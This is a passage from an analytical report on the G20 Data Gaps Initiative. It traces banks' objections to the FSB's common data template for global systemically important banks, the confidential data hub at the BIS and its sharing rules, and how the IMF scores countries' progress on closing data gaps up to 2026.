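The consultation had 31 numbered questions. Many asked respondents to rate the extra cost of an option from 1 (little or none) to 5 (extremely costly) and to explain the score. The FSB's *Data Gaps* web page lists 28 responses: 14 from individual financial institutions, 11 from industry associations, and 3 from other firms and private individuals. The FSB published only the associations' comments, so the scores of the individual banks, which knew most about their own costs, are not public.

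The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association whose members included every bank that might have to report, declined to estimate costs. Wright (2011), in *IIF Comments on the FSB's Consultation Paper on Understanding Financial Linkages*, argued that nobody could estimate them because the FSB had not yet defined the items. For instance, the industry had no common method of calculating an exposure, so two banks might estimate the cost of two different reports. The objection was a good one, because a score of 3 or 4 for an undefined item is a poor measure of its cost. The missing definitions would also have made the data hard to compare across banks.

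Wright also thought that the initial cost would probably exceed the benefit and that a month was too short for consultation. The IIF considered weekly reports excessive because a bank's largest exposures change slowly. It thought a three-day delay was unrealistic because banks would be using unfamiliar definitions and would need time to check the figures.

Four other associations (GFMA, the American Bankers Association, The Clearing House and the Financial Services Roundtable) responded jointly in *Comments on the Consultative Document Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011). GFMA represents securities firms worldwide, and The Clearing House belongs to large commercial banks. The associations supported the idea of a common template but thought the FSB wanted it to serve too many purposes. They counted five, from supervising single banks to managing crises, and considered the data well suited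 to only one, analysing risks to the whole system. They advised the FSB to standardise the definitions in existing reports first, and then to begin with a small template for that one purpose.

Banks also disliked the requests that might have replaced some of the detail in regular reports. Caudal, writing for another association, opposed passive data because a bank would need the same systems and checks even if it did not send the figures regularly. The four associations expected open-ended ad hoc requests to be prohibitively expensive. Their objection is reasonable for new breakdowns, since a bank that has not recorded a borrower's sector cannot easily supply it later, but it is weaker where authorities want an existing report more often. The FSB therefore found it hard to decide what to leave out of the regular template, since anything it omitted might be unavailable in a crisis.

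The FSB held its first workshop with the banks in Basel in May 2012, and a second in October 2013 on the funding data and the detailed balance sheet. By then it had drafts with proper technical notes, and the objections became more specific. After the second workshop, IIF, GFMA, The Clearing House and FFI (a Finnish industry federation) responded with *Financial Stability Board (FSB) Common Data Template Workshop* (2013). The associations calculated from the FSB's worked example that a bank might have to complete up to 7,000 spreadsheets for one part of the balance sheet template, which by then covered 200 countries. The figure equals 200 countries × 7 currencies × 5 maturities, so it may mean one sheet of sectors and instruments for each combination, though the associations did not explain it that way.

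They proposed starting with about ten countries and five currencies, and cross-tabulating only those two categories. They argued that if ten countries covered 75 percent of exposures and five more brought the total to 95 percent, detailed figures for the other 185 might not be worth the cost. For funding, they wanted to start with no more than ten named providers. They also asked for trial runs before the templates were final, and for at least twelve months to prepare after the FSB had settled each one, instead of the six it seemed to have in mind.

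Some of the problems the associations described would have been hard to solve however much the banks spent. A bank knows who has deposited money with it, but often not who holds the debt securities it has sold, because investors trade them. The FSB partly addressed this in its draft by asking each G-SIB to report which tradable debt of other G-SIBs it held. For commercial paper (short-term company debt), however, the FSB assumed that the first buyer keeps it, and the associations replied that the first buyer is usually a dealer who sells it on. The FSB also wanted banks to group affiliated lenders together, including investment vehicles outside a lender's consolidated accounts, but no bank could see the full structure of another bank's group.

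The associations also warned that the amount one bank reported lending to another would rarely match the amount the other reported borrowing, because of errors and differences in time zones and definitions. They asked the FSB not to make banks reconcile the figures.

The banks sometimes wanted stricter requirements than the FSB did. The FSB would have accepted other codes approved by supervisors, but the banks pressed it to require the legal entity identifier, a new international code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. A common code lets analysts recognise the same counterparty in every bank's report, which they must do to calculate the column totals.

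The FSB and the banking associations disagreed most fundamentally about the banks' own systems. The FSB believed that a bank that could not add up its exposures by counterparty and market could not manage its risks either, so a demanding template would be useful even before anyone analysed the results. The associations wanted to leave improving those systems to the Basel Committee, which had issued separate principles on banks' risk data. The Top 20 reports give some support to each side. The banks' lasting trouble with checking their data suggests they needed the pressure, but the associations cited the move from daily to weekly reports as evidence that frequent deadlines lower the quality of the data.

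### Ten years instead of three

The FSB had always planned to introduce the template in stages. The table compares its tentative dates from 2011 with what happened.

| Phase | Main new data | Date planned in 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposures to named counterparties | End of 2012 | Began March 2013 |
| 2 | Funding from named providers | End of 2013 | By May 2014, planned for 2015 |
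| 3 | Detailed balance sheet by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | End of 2014 | Began September 2019 in the United States; under way in all jurisdictions by the DGI's 2021 progress report |

The first phase was almost on time because it required little that was new. The FSB (2013) announced that banks would report their aggregate exposures under the existing guidelines for the BIS banking statistics. Supervisors in several countries had also been collecting named exposures for years through the Top 20 project. The banks lost the argument about frequency in this phase and had to report their 50 largest exposures every week. The data went to the new hub at the BIS, which shared reports only with the participating supervisory authorities.

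In September 2014 the hub proposed adding separate forms for exposures to governments and to clearing houses, and changing the top 50 list to include every other bank that reported to the hub. The change to the list matters to anyone mapping the whole network because, if Bank B is missing from Bank A's list, an analyst cannot tell whether the exposure is zero or just below the cut-off. Writing for the IIF, Schraa (2014) complained in *Draft "Guidelines for reporting institution-to-institution credit exposure data"* that banks had received too little notice and that the revisions came just over a year after official reporting began. Schraa suggested that each bank fix its list of counterparties for a year instead of a month.

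Governments and clearing houses could also have supplied some of this information more directly. The IIF pointed out that clearing houses know all their members' positions, while the proposed form covered only privately negotiated derivatives. It added that the Basel Committee's rules would require banks to report their large exposures to both governments and clearing houses, though not until 2019.

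In May 2014 the FSB announced that the funding data would follow in 2015. It also planned a "quantitative impact analysis" for the detailed balance sheet, to test the template and its instructions and find out where banks would have difficulty. This partly met the banks' request for trial runs. According to The Clearing House's *TCH Joins Trades in Comment Letter on FSB Data Gaps Initiative Statement* (2014), the associations still wanted to know how the analysis and the trial runs would fit together, and they again raised the confidentiality of the data.

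The trial led the FSB to simplify the template. *Comments on the revised Phase 3 template* (Schraa, 2015) reported after another workshop in Basel that the FSB had removed the detailed breakdowns of derivatives, which the trial had shown to be burdensome and of little analytical value. The FSB had also cut the list of countries from 200 to at most 35 for each bank, counting only those where the bank had at least $2 billion at stake. For some banks, that threshold alone would cut the list to between seven and ten. Banks would break down the debt securities they had issued only by maturity and currency, since they did not know who held them.

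The IIF asked for further cuts. It wanted the FSB to start with no more than ten countries, to leave out guarantees and undrawn credit lines at first, and to group all non-bank financial institutions into one category. It also objected to a proposal to let authorities request details on an extra country at a couple of weeks' notice. By December the IIF (2015) thought the FSB had dealt with many of the issues and made the template less complex, although the requirements remained substantial. Most of its remaining comments were about unclear instructions.

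The industry's demands explain only part of the delay. In October 2014 the IIF expected the FSB to settle the balance sheet template by April 2015. In June 2015 it thought live reporting could start in the last quarter of 2016 at the earliest, or preferably early in 2017, if the FSB adopted the template that September. American banks started more than two years after the later of those dates. Schraa had warned that national agencies would need to issue their own documents and perhaps go through formal rule-making, because the FSB leaves them to implement its templates. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the notice that adopted the American form, appeared in April 2019, five months before the first reporting date.

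Another drawback of the phasing was that the detailed balance sheets, which Borio had considered more important than the named exposures, came last. The FSB began with the exposures partly because supervisors already knew how to collect them.

### The form that American banks now complete

The Federal Reserve's *Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data on Assets and Liabilities* (2019) shows how the United States implemented the third phase. Every US-based G-SIB completes it each quarter. The bank first gives a balance sheet for the whole group, with breakdowns by currency and remaining maturity. It then completes a separate table for each country above the threshold, up to the maximum of 35. These tables divide its assets and liabilities by counterparty sector and, in separate columns, by remaining maturity.

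The country tables have twelve types of financial asset, from residential loans to derivatives, and at most nine columns for sectors and maturities. That makes at most 12 × 9 × 35 = 3,780 figures for assets, much closer to the small version of 2011 than to the large one. The design improves on the small version by showing how soon a bank's claims on each country fall due. The only currency data in the country tables is a memorandum line for cross-border positions in foreign currency. A supervisor can see what a bank has lent to Turkish companies and, separately, how much of its lending to Turkey is short-term, but still cannot see how much those companies must repay in dollars within the next few months.

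Much of the detail on shadow banking has also gone. In 2011 the FSB had said that better data on the links between banks and different kinds of non-bank were a priority, and its longer list of sectors had eight separate entries for non-banks, including hedge funds, money market funds, insurers and pension funds. The American form puts them in a single column, as the IIF had wanted. Supervisors who want to know about banks' exposure to hedge funds must look for large individual funds among the named counterparties or use another source.

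The banks had less success with guarantees and credit lines. They must still report those they have given, by country. The two sides compromised on deadlines. The FSB proposed four weeks in 2011 and seven in 2013, while the banks asked for ten weeks and later suggested an outer limit of 90 days. American banks have 50 days after most quarters and 65 after the end of the year, when they are busiest. The form covers only immediate borrowers, so it does not show where the final risk lies after guarantees and hedges.

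The Federal Reserve estimated that each report takes a bank 568 hours, or 2,272 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time employee works. The estimate does not separately show the cost of building the systems, which had been the banks' main worry. In 2025 the Federal Reserve extended the form for three years without changing it, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* (2025).

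## The confidential data hub in Basel since 2013

A bank sends its completed template to its supervisor, which forwards it to the International Data Hub. The hub, a unit at the BIS, stores the largest banks' data confidentially, combines it and reports back to the supervisors. Its rules about who may see the data are the part of the DGI most relevant to AI companies' private evidence.

### From the bank to Basel and back

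Suppose a German bank deals with a large hedge fund group. The bank first combines its dealings with all the group's companies under one identifier, then works out whether the group is among its 50 largest counterparties. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013), a presentation by the FSB's secretariat, gave the formula from the hub's first year. The formula added the bank's potential loss on derivatives, the money it had placed with the counterparty for a short term, and its holdings of securities the counterparty had issued. If those amounts were $1.5 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion (invented figures), the bank would rank the group by the total, $2 billion. The formula excluded ordinary loans, so a company that had borrowed a lot from the bank but traded little with it could be left off the list.

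The bank had three days to send each weekly or monthly list to the German supervisor. The data go through the supervisor because it, unlike the BIS, has the legal power to demand them. The supervisor is responsible for their quality and sends them to Basel through a secure channel. Hub staff then check whether the submission is accurate, complete and on time, and raise any problems with the supervisor.

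The hub adds the German bank's $2 billion to what other banks have reported for the same group. If the total is $25 billion, the supervisor can learn from the hub's standard report that its bank is one of several with large positions in that group. The reports name the institutions, according to a talk by a New York Fed official (Tracy 2016, *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*). A supervisor who wants something beyond the standard reports, such as another country's raw figures, needs the consent of the authorities that supplied the data.

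The figures on whole countries and sectors follow the same route more slowly. In 2013 they came quarterly, with a ten-week delay, so supervisors would not have had end-of-December figures until mid-March. The lists of named counterparties were meant to arrive faster, but by October 2023 Hsu described the hub's datasets as monthly and quarterly, which suggests that the weekly collection had ended.

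### One vote for each jurisdiction

The supervisors share data under the Multilateral Framework, a memorandum of understanding that bank supervisors and central banks from eleven jurisdictions had signed by May 2016. They assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu. Under the framework, they may use the data only for purposes such as supervising banks and monitoring risks to the whole financial system. Oung also listed "reciprocity" among its controls, which presumably means that an authority must supply data on its own banks to receive data on other countries' banks.

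According to the BIS, the hub sends regular reports to designated staff at the supervisory authorities in the banks' home countries, and occasional special reports to selected international institutions. A country that is home to none of these banks receives neither, even if its companies borrow heavily from them.

The Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials from the member supervisors, monitors compliance and decides on changes to the framework. Each jurisdiction has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. Unanimity protects a supervisor from a majority that wants to release its banks' confidential data, but it also makes wider sharing hard to agree on. If each of eleven members independently had a 95 percent chance of approving a proposal (an invented figure), the chance of unanimous approval would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 percent.

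The FSB had designed the template but left national authorities to maintain it after the launch. The first reports went only to supervisors, so neither the FSB nor the IMF, which had led the search for data gaps, could see what the banks reported.

### What the IMF wanted

The IMF had hoped for access from the start. In May 2011 its executive board, which represents the member countries, discussed the planned template. According to the published summary (IMF, 2011), the directors agreed on the need for more detailed financial data, broken down by country, sector, instrument, maturity and currency. Most of them encouraged the staff to help finish the template and to set up a way for official institutions to share the data.

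The board was less united about data on individual banks. A number of directors doubted that supervisory information was relevant to the IMF's job of monitoring economies, and a few preferred that the IMF encourage countries to publish more. The directors acknowledged that some countries' laws restricted sharing data on individual firms. They left the decision on access to the FSB.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) later reported that the crisis had shown that the IMF had too little access to detailed banking data. But the evaluators also doubted whether IMF teams could use such data, which gave supervisors a reason not to hurry.

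*Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014), another presentation from the FSB's secretariat, set out a compromise in three phases. Home supervisors would have access in the first phase, and the central banks of the same countries would join them in the second. In the third, the BIS, FSB and IMF would also receive data, but only on exposures to whole countries and sectors. The BIS was included because hosting the hub did not entitle the rest of the institution to see the data.

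In March 2015, after a review of the legal obstacles, the FSB's members decided to give the three institutions wider access through specific reports. In July 2017, Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote that the Hub Governance Group and the institutions were still settling the details, six years after the IMF's board had discussed the matter. According to Hsu, the three institutions were receiving aggregated monitoring reports by October 2023. The table shows the resulting arrangement.

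| Who | What they can receive | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Designated staff at home supervisors | Standard reports that name institutions | Membership of the framework |
| The same authorities | Raw data and special analyses | Consent of the authorities that supplied the data |
| Designated staff at selected international institutions | Aggregated special reports, from time to time | Approval of all participating authorities |
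| Anyone else | Nothing | – |

This is less than the IMF's staff might have hoped for in 2011, but enough for some of its work. For example, an economist who monitors Indonesia can use an aggregate to see that the large banks as a group are cutting lending to Indonesian companies, and may not need to know which banks are responsible. The aggregates are much less useful for a problem like the monoline episode. Under the 2014 plan, the international institutions would never receive exposures to named counterparties, so they could not see that many banks were relying on the same insurer.

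### Which banks report

In October 2023, 25 G-SIBs and five banks that matter mainly to their own countries' financial systems supplied data to the hub, according to Hsu, whose count appears to be the most recent public one. The banks came from 11 jurisdictions, the same number as in 2016. Each supplied "one or more" of the datasets, so any one dataset may cover fewer than 30 banks. The BIS gives no number in its own description of the hub.

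The 25 reporting banks made up more than 80 percent of all G-SIBs. Tissot and Bese Goksu explain that some G-SIBs do not report because their home countries have not joined, but do not name the banks or the countries. The missing banks are probably Chinese. The FSB's November 2022 list had 30 banks, including four Chinese banks and Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in June 2023. Removing those five leaves exactly 25, but the hub's members have not confirmed this inference.

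A bank outside the hub still appears in the data if it is one of a reporting bank's 50 largest counterparties. Supervisors can then see what the reporting bank stands to lose if the outside bank fails, which would be a column in the monoline table. But they cannot see the outside bank's own exposures, which would be its row, so they cannot tell from the hub's data whom it would fail to pay or which losses might bring it down.

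The same is true of every insurer, hedge fund and other non-bank. In 2015 the G20 asked the FSB to investigate a similar template for large non-bank institutions, starting with insurers. The FSB later postponed this work because insurance supervisors had adopted a different approach to systemic risk, as the IMF and FSB reported in 2022.

### What supervisors have done with the data

The best-known use of the pooled data came before the hub existed, when supervisors relied on the Top 20 reports during the euro debt crisis. European authorities also published banks' holdings of government debt in their 2010 and 2011 stress tests, so Hsu's view that authorities had no other way to see the whole picture needs some qualification. The Top 20 reports probably added most on banks outside Europe and on what banks owed one another. The hub based its first reports on them, and several of the staff who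 had set them up later worked on the hub.

Since then the hub has analysed clearing houses, the collateral that banks demand on derivatives, and maturity and currency mismatches. Hsu singled out its ability to combine datasets, and gave dollar funding and exposure to non-bank financial institutions as examples.

Tracy's talk shows why an analyst would want to combine them. If a money market fund suffers losses and its investors withdraw their money, the fund stops lending dollars to banks, and investors may leave similar funds too. Authorities then need to know which banks depend on such funds, how many dollars each will have to replace and how soon. Named funding data can identify the lenders, and the balance sheets can show which banks have lent dollars for longer than they have borrowed them. With both, central banks could judge whether to open swap lines, through which one central bank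 supplies its currency to another to lend to local banks. Tracy presented this as something the data would make possible. Seven years later, Hsu confirmed that the hub had worked on dollar funding but did not say what it had found or whether any central bank had acted on the results.

Accounts of the pandemic are similarly general. *The central banking contribution to international statistics*, an article on the BIS's work, reports that data on individual banks helped supervisors follow the largest institutions' credit exposures and funding. But the BIS also holds bank-level data for the Basel Committee, and the article does not separate the hub's contribution. The IMF and FSB cite Germany as an example of national use. German authorities combine the hub's data on G-SIBs with several other sources to estimate how losses could spread between banks, and from banks to non-banks, in different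 scenarios.

Hsu's most detailed recent example was a popular trade in which hedge funds profit from small differences between the prices of US government bonds and bond futures. The example did not come from the hub, but Hsu said authorities could see the trade because data collection had improved in the same ways as at the hub, and cited a Federal Reserve study of hedge funds.

Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. The reports are secret, and nearly all the evidence comes from people who built the hub, use it or work for institutions that run it. None of them has described a case in which a hub report led a supervisor to make a bank reduce a position. Such cases may exist, since a supervisor would have good reason to keep them quiet. Participants are also fairly modest about the hub's influence. When asked in 2016 whether the new data would change policy or supervision, Tracy answered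 "Hard to say", but believed they would. Hsu argued at the hub's tenth anniversary that the main benefits came less from the reports than from supervisors working together to ask and answer questions.

In an early outside assessment, *The Managers of Information*, Moschella and Clegg (2013) called the DGI a "job half done" because it had improved data collection more than the ability to analyse the results. They were writing mainly about the IMF, and the hub has since built up its own analysis. But if only the hub and a few authorities can work with the data, much depends on how good their analysts are.

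### Whether the secrecy is necessary

The main argument for secrecy is that authorities would not share the data without it. Moschella and Clegg note that governments are often reluctant to give international organisations sensitive information. A supervisor has more reason than most to be reluctant, because the figures could damage the banks it oversees. If the public learned that a bank had a $10 billion exposure to a failing fund, the bank's lenders might withdraw their money before anyone could establish how much of the exposure was covered by collateral.

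The data also include confidential information about third parties. Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that a bank's list of counterparties can identify companies that do not report to the hub and have a different supervisor. They regard sharing as a process of building trust, in which each step has to succeed before members will consider the next. On this view, strict rules made it possible to start sharing, and the hub was the first arrangement under which countries regularly shared supervisory data on individual institutions for policy analysis.

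Two industry groups that represent banks, GFMA and the IIF, also asked the FSB to clarify how authorities would use the data and keep them confidential, and to consult on the arrangements. Banks' consent matters less than governments', though, because supervisors can compel banks to report but share the data with Basel voluntarily.

These arguments are strongest for recent figures on named counterparties. Much of the country and sector data that the hub held in 2017 was already public in the United States, though other countries had stricter rules. The euro crisis also showed that secrecy can worsen a panic. The FSB observed in 2011 that the lack of good figures on banks' holdings of government debt had made lenders more defensive, and that authorities had to publish such figures to reduce the uncertainty. Publication helps sound banks that lenders wrongly suspect, but it can cause a weak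 bank to fail.

One compromise would be to publish totals for all the banks together. Tracy mentioned in 2016 that authorities might consider this, to make markets more efficient and stable. The totals could still reveal individual banks' data, because with only about 30 banks and a detailed breakdown, some would come from just one or two banks. Broader categories and a delay of a year or more would remove much of that risk. The BIS's current description of the hub rules out sharing the data outside the approved institutions and mentions no public version.

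Rahmouni-Rousseau proposed strengthening the hub's own analysis as another way to get more use from the data without releasing them. The hub's staff could then answer more questions, which would help officials, but academics and the public would still be unable to check the work. Rahmouni-Rousseau also told the 2014 conference that authorities' use of the data was becoming more important in judging whether the collection was worth its cost. The public can see part of that cost, such as the 2,272 hours a year that the Federal Reserve estimates each American G-SIB spends on the balance sheet form, but has almost no way to measure the benefit.

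## Scoring progress and changing the list, 2015 to 2026

Most DGI data are less sensitive than the hub's. They are national statistics that governments and central banks publish, so anyone can check whether a country has produced them. Getting countries to produce them is harder. A supervisor can compel a bank to complete the template, but the DGI is voluntary, and nobody can use it to make Brazil or Japan publish quarterly household accounts.

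### From definitions to regular figures

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors closed the first phase in September 2015 and endorsed a second, which also had twenty recommendations. According to the IMF and FSB's closing report on the second phase, *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022), the first phase had mainly developed concepts and methods, though it also improved some data collections. In the second, every participant was supposed to publish a minimum common set of figures regularly.

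The list also changed, gaining separate items on shadow banking, commercial property prices and data sharing between agencies. It lost its separate item on system-wide leverage and maturity mismatch, one of the top three priorities of 2009, probably because something so hard to define was a poor fit for a programme built around regular publication.

Action plans set a target for each recommendation and often an easier intermediate one. For government finances, for example, the intermediate target was annual figures by 2019 and the final target was quarterly figures. For securities statistics, each government also wrote a "self-commitment" listing the data it promised to supply, and the IMF and FSB tracked how much it delivered.

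Each year governments assessed their own progress, and the IMF and FSB reported to the ministers and governors. A public dashboard used colours to show whether each G20 member had met each target fully, partly or not at all. Officials compared progress at a yearly conference and at workshops on particular subjects, where they could also get technical help.

The IMF and FSB call this a "peer pressure mechanism". An official whose country has missed more targets than its neighbours has to explain this at the next conference, but can also use it to argue for more money from a minister. The money seems to have mattered a good deal. The IMF and FSB reported that backing from central banks and finance ministries enabled statistical programmes to secure the resources they needed.

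The programme also kept countries involved by being flexible about its targets. Participants revisited them at workshops and sometimes agreed on a fallback for countries that could not meet them. This was sensible, but it makes the dashboard harder to interpret, because some targets were much easier than others. For example, the target for measures of how risk is distributed among banks was only to "contribute to the discussions".

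### What countries were publishing by the end of 2021

The second phase ended in December 2021, six months late because of the pandemic. The table gives some results from the closing report. The G20 then had 20 members: 19 countries and the European Union.

| Data | G20 members reporting |
|---|---|
| At least six of seven indicators of banks' financial health | All |
| Residential property prices | All |
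| Foreign assets and liabilities, quarterly | 20 |
| The same, broken down by currency | 8 |
| Non-financial accounts by sector, annual (all or part) | 16 |
| Non-financial accounts by sector, quarterly (all or part) | 10 |
| Government finances, quarterly (target or fallback) | 14 |
| Debt of general government | 12 |
| Commercial property prices | 10 |

Property price data clearly improved after 2010, when the BIS held thirteen residential indices and one commercial index, but there was still no common method for the commercial figures.

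Members made less progress on the sectoral accounts. Non-financial accounts record what households, companies, governments and other sectors earn, spend and invest. With quarterly figures, an economist can see within months whether a recession is hurting households or companies more. Ten members reported all or part of the quarterly series, and the other half of the G20 reported none of it. Sectoral accounts already had an agreed framework in 2010, so a lack of agreed concepts can't explain this. According to the IMF and FSB, countries had to build integrated systems to manage and reconcile data from many sources.

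All these items were on the same dashboard and went to the same ministers, so the difference between 20 and 10 probably has more to do with cost and capacity than with peer pressure. Peer pressure may still have helped. The closing report and its announcement, FSB (2022), both gave it part of the credit, but the IMF and FSB ran the mechanism, and nobody has estimated how much countries would have published without it.

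Governments supplied examples of the data in use. Canada published quarterly figures on the distribution of household wealth, which its authorities could use to adjust their pandemic response. Indonesia used residential property prices when deciding what share of a property's value banks could lend as a mortgage.

Most of the unfinished work went back to the agencies already responsible for each dataset, and annual monitoring was to continue. Household distribution and some data-sharing work moved into the third phase.

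### Who chose climate, households and fintech

Finance ministers and central bank governors set the direction of the third phase in 2021, when they asked the IMF to plan a possible new initiative. They singled out the need for better environmental data and wider use of the data that digitalisation produces. IMF staff submitted a concept note that July, then drafted a workplan with the FSB and the other agencies.

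The drafters consulted the statisticians who would compile the data, some national users, and the G20 groups on sustainable finance and on financial inclusion. They then relaxed some deadlines and changed the requirements for the "second-best targets" for countries that cannot manage the full version. Ministers received a first version in July 2022 and asked for one that took more account of national circumstances. G20 leaders welcomed the result in Bali that November.

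Of the workplan's fourteen recommendations, seven are on climate change, two are on the distribution of income and wealth among households, and three are on fintech (financial services delivered through new technology). The last two are on access to data held by private companies and government departments, and on data sharing.

The initiative's focus moved away from systemic risk partly because the IMF and FSB considered the gaps from the 2008 crisis largely filled, and partly because the G20 was by then working on climate, inequality and digital finance. These subjects still overlap with systemic risk, since climate damage, fintech lending and crypto assets could all threaten financial stability. But the third phase began with subjects that ministers already considered important, whereas in 2009 the IMF had asked officials what information they had lacked during the crisis. Nothing in the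 published account suggests that anyone repeated that exercise, even though the pandemic had just given officials a new crisis to learn from.

### How the third phase keeps score

The IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), the latest progress report, uses two scores. The first, readiness, is a judgement about each recommendation as a whole. To fill a gap, statisticians need an agreed method, source data (with tools to process them) and a reporting template. Readiness is high if all three exist, moderate if two do and low otherwise.

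Energy accounts, which show how much energy households and each industry use, score high. They have an international method, a questionnaire that serves as the template, and national energy statistics as a source. The IMF and its partners are developing a spreadsheet tool to convert those statistics into the right form. Government subsidies that affect the climate get only a moderate score because their template is unfinished. Countries are testing the template in a pilot that runs until December 2026.

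The second score records what each of the 25 participating economies has done. A government chooses one of four answers:

- **Closed:** the data are on an official public website.
- **Being addressed:** the government has a programme of work, or plans to set one up, and has allocated resources to it.
- **Not material:** the country does not need the data to make effective policy.
- **Not an immediate priority:** the country does need the data but cannot spare the resources.

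The fourth answer is easily misread. A government that chooses it is admitting that the gap matters.

Twelve recommendations and 25 economies make 300 pairs. The table gives the results for August 2025.

| No. | Gap | Readiness | Closed | Being addressed | Not material | Not a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greenhouse gas accounts and national carbon footprints | High | 7 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
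| 2 | Energy accounts | High | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Carbon footprints of foreign direct investment | Moderate | 5 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Climate finance (green bonds and shares) | High | 0 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Indicators of future climate risk | Moderate | 1 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | Subsidies that affect the climate | Moderate | 0 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | Spending on limiting and adapting to climate change | Moderate | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
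| 8 | Distribution of household income, consumption and saving | High | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | Distribution of household wealth | High | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | Fintech credit | High | 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | Digital money | High | 0 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | Access to finance through fintech | High | 0 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| | **Total** | | **38** | **187** | **5** | **70** |

Countries had therefore closed about 13 percent of the gaps, were working on 62 percent and had put off 23 percent. The phase runs to 2027 and many of the promised dates fall late in it, so the 13 percent figure does not by itself mean that the programme is failing. On climate finance, 22 economies have made self-commitments covering more than 20,000 new data series, some of which they plan to publish only at the end of 2026 or 2027.

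Even for the eight recommendations with a high readiness score, countries had closed only 32 of 200 gaps, and 21 of those 32 were in the first two rows. One of the eight is digital money, which covers central banks' digital currencies, stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value) and other crypto assets. No economy had closed that gap, although a method and templates exist and the IMF lists possible data sources, including central bank records, tax returns and household surveys.

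The weak point is access to data that somebody already holds. According to the IMF's *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference Key Takeaways* (2025), the Bank of Spain told the Cape Town conference in June 2025 that data on crypto assets are collected under EU law for supervision, not statistics, which creates legal obstacles to using them for the DGI. Argentina has a similar problem because it requires crypto firms to register and report but does not ask them for the information the template needs. A readiness score that counts data as available because somebody holds them will be too optimistic whenever the holder cannot or will not share them. Access is also the main difficulty with evidence held by AI developers.

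The two recommendations on access and sharing are meant to deal with this, but they have neither of the two scores. The IMF and its partners are instead testing a yes-or-no questionnaire that marks a statistical organisation from 0 to 100 on its laws, strategy, governance and skills. When the IMF asked economies in 2025 whether access and sharing had improved over the year, eleven said yes, ten reported no change and four did not answer. The most important change was in the EU, which adopted a law in December 2024 that, unlike a DGI recommendation, is binding. It obliges private companies in general to make data available for European statistics.

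### Countries marking their own work

The status scores depend heavily on each government's own judgement. For the 2025 survey, the heads of the international task teams that run the recommendations first rated every economy. Where a government did not reply, the IMF used the task team's rating and marked it in red on the dashboard. The task team ratings provide a second opinion from people who know the data, but the IMF does not publish them alongside the governments' ratings, so readers cannot see how often the two disagreed.

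In 2024 the IMF rated South Korea and the EU as having closed the gap on household income, consumption and saving. In 2025 it changed both ratings from "closed" to "being addressed" because the two were not yet publishing results within 18 months of the period the figures described. That left only two economies with a "closed" rating. The correction is a good sign, since somebody checked the claims against the full requirement. It also means that two of the 2024 ratings were wrong, even though the requirement was easy to verify from publication dates.

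The ratings for foreign direct investment look more doubtful. This recommendation calls for estimates of the carbon emissions connected with companies' investments abroad. Five economies are counted as having closed the gap (a footnote in the same report says four). But the IMF says these economies have supplied only the inputs. The task team still has to combine them with global data to estimate the footprints, and the economies must then approve the results. Policymakers could not yet use the figures, so the gap was still open by the survey's own definition.

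The largest category, "being addressed", is the least informative because it can cover a country that will publish next month or one that has budgeted for a programme it has not started. At Cape Town, South Africa's central bank described detailed plans for its household accounts, with a first submission in March 2026. Argentina used a single sentence in each of its published notes on recommendations 5, 6 and 7 to say that it is addressing the gap, but these count the same as South Africa's answer in the total of 187.

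Readiness ratings can also be generous. Greenhouse gas accounts and carbon footprints are rated high, as is household wealth, although the footprint template is still being developed and the household wealth guidance is still a draft.

The dashboard is still useful. The first answer is the easiest to check, because it depends only on whether the data are on a public website, and the Korean and European corrections suggest that the checks have some effect. The IMF could learn more from the other answers by asking for a publication date and reporting how many governments met it. It already has such dates for climate finance.

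### When to stop working on a gap

By 2025 some task teams were running out of work, and the agencies needed a rule for closing down their part of the programme. The IMF and FSB had faced the same question near the end of the first phase, when their 2014 progress report set benchmarks for calling each recommendation complete. The agencies brought a new proposal to Cape Town, under which a recommendation would move from "implementation" to "monitoring" when it met three conditions:

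1. The method is final and participants have endorsed it.
2. Reporting templates are available.
3. Every economy that committed to a target has published the data at least once.

Energy accounts come closest. The method and template exist, and fourteen economies publish the figures. If the nine still working on them have all committed to a target, the task team must wait for the slowest.

The third condition has a gap because it leaves out countries that made no commitment. Nine of the 25 economies consider data on household wealth necessary but not an immediate priority. If the other sixteen each published once, the recommendation could move to monitoring while these nine still lacked data they say they need. Such a rule also gives a cautious government a reason to promise less. One round of publication is weak evidence that a series will last. South Africa, for example, intends to publish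 its household accounts only every three years.

Participants in Cape Town supported the proposal but did not want the decision to be "formulaic". They wanted the conditions to prompt a discussion among the national coordinators, who would then decide. They also asked for a clear definition of monitoring that included peer review and structured progress tracking as well as routine data checks. Their concern is reasonable, since some countries rely on international attention to keep the work going at home.

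Retiring old items would make room for new ones. So far the list has changed only between phases, in 2015 and 2022, so a gap that became obvious in 2023 might have to wait until after 2027. Participants at the conference discussed a faster process for any future phase, but some feared "initiative fatigue" if new requests kept arriving before statisticians had finished with the old ones. The agencies agreed to draft a framework for closing recommendations and to look further at how to add new gaps. They promised to include both in the 2026 progress report.

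### The list in 2026

In November 2025 the IMF (2025) announced that the next global conference would take place in June 2026. Neither a summary of that conference nor a 2026 progress report appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the agencies have settled the rules.

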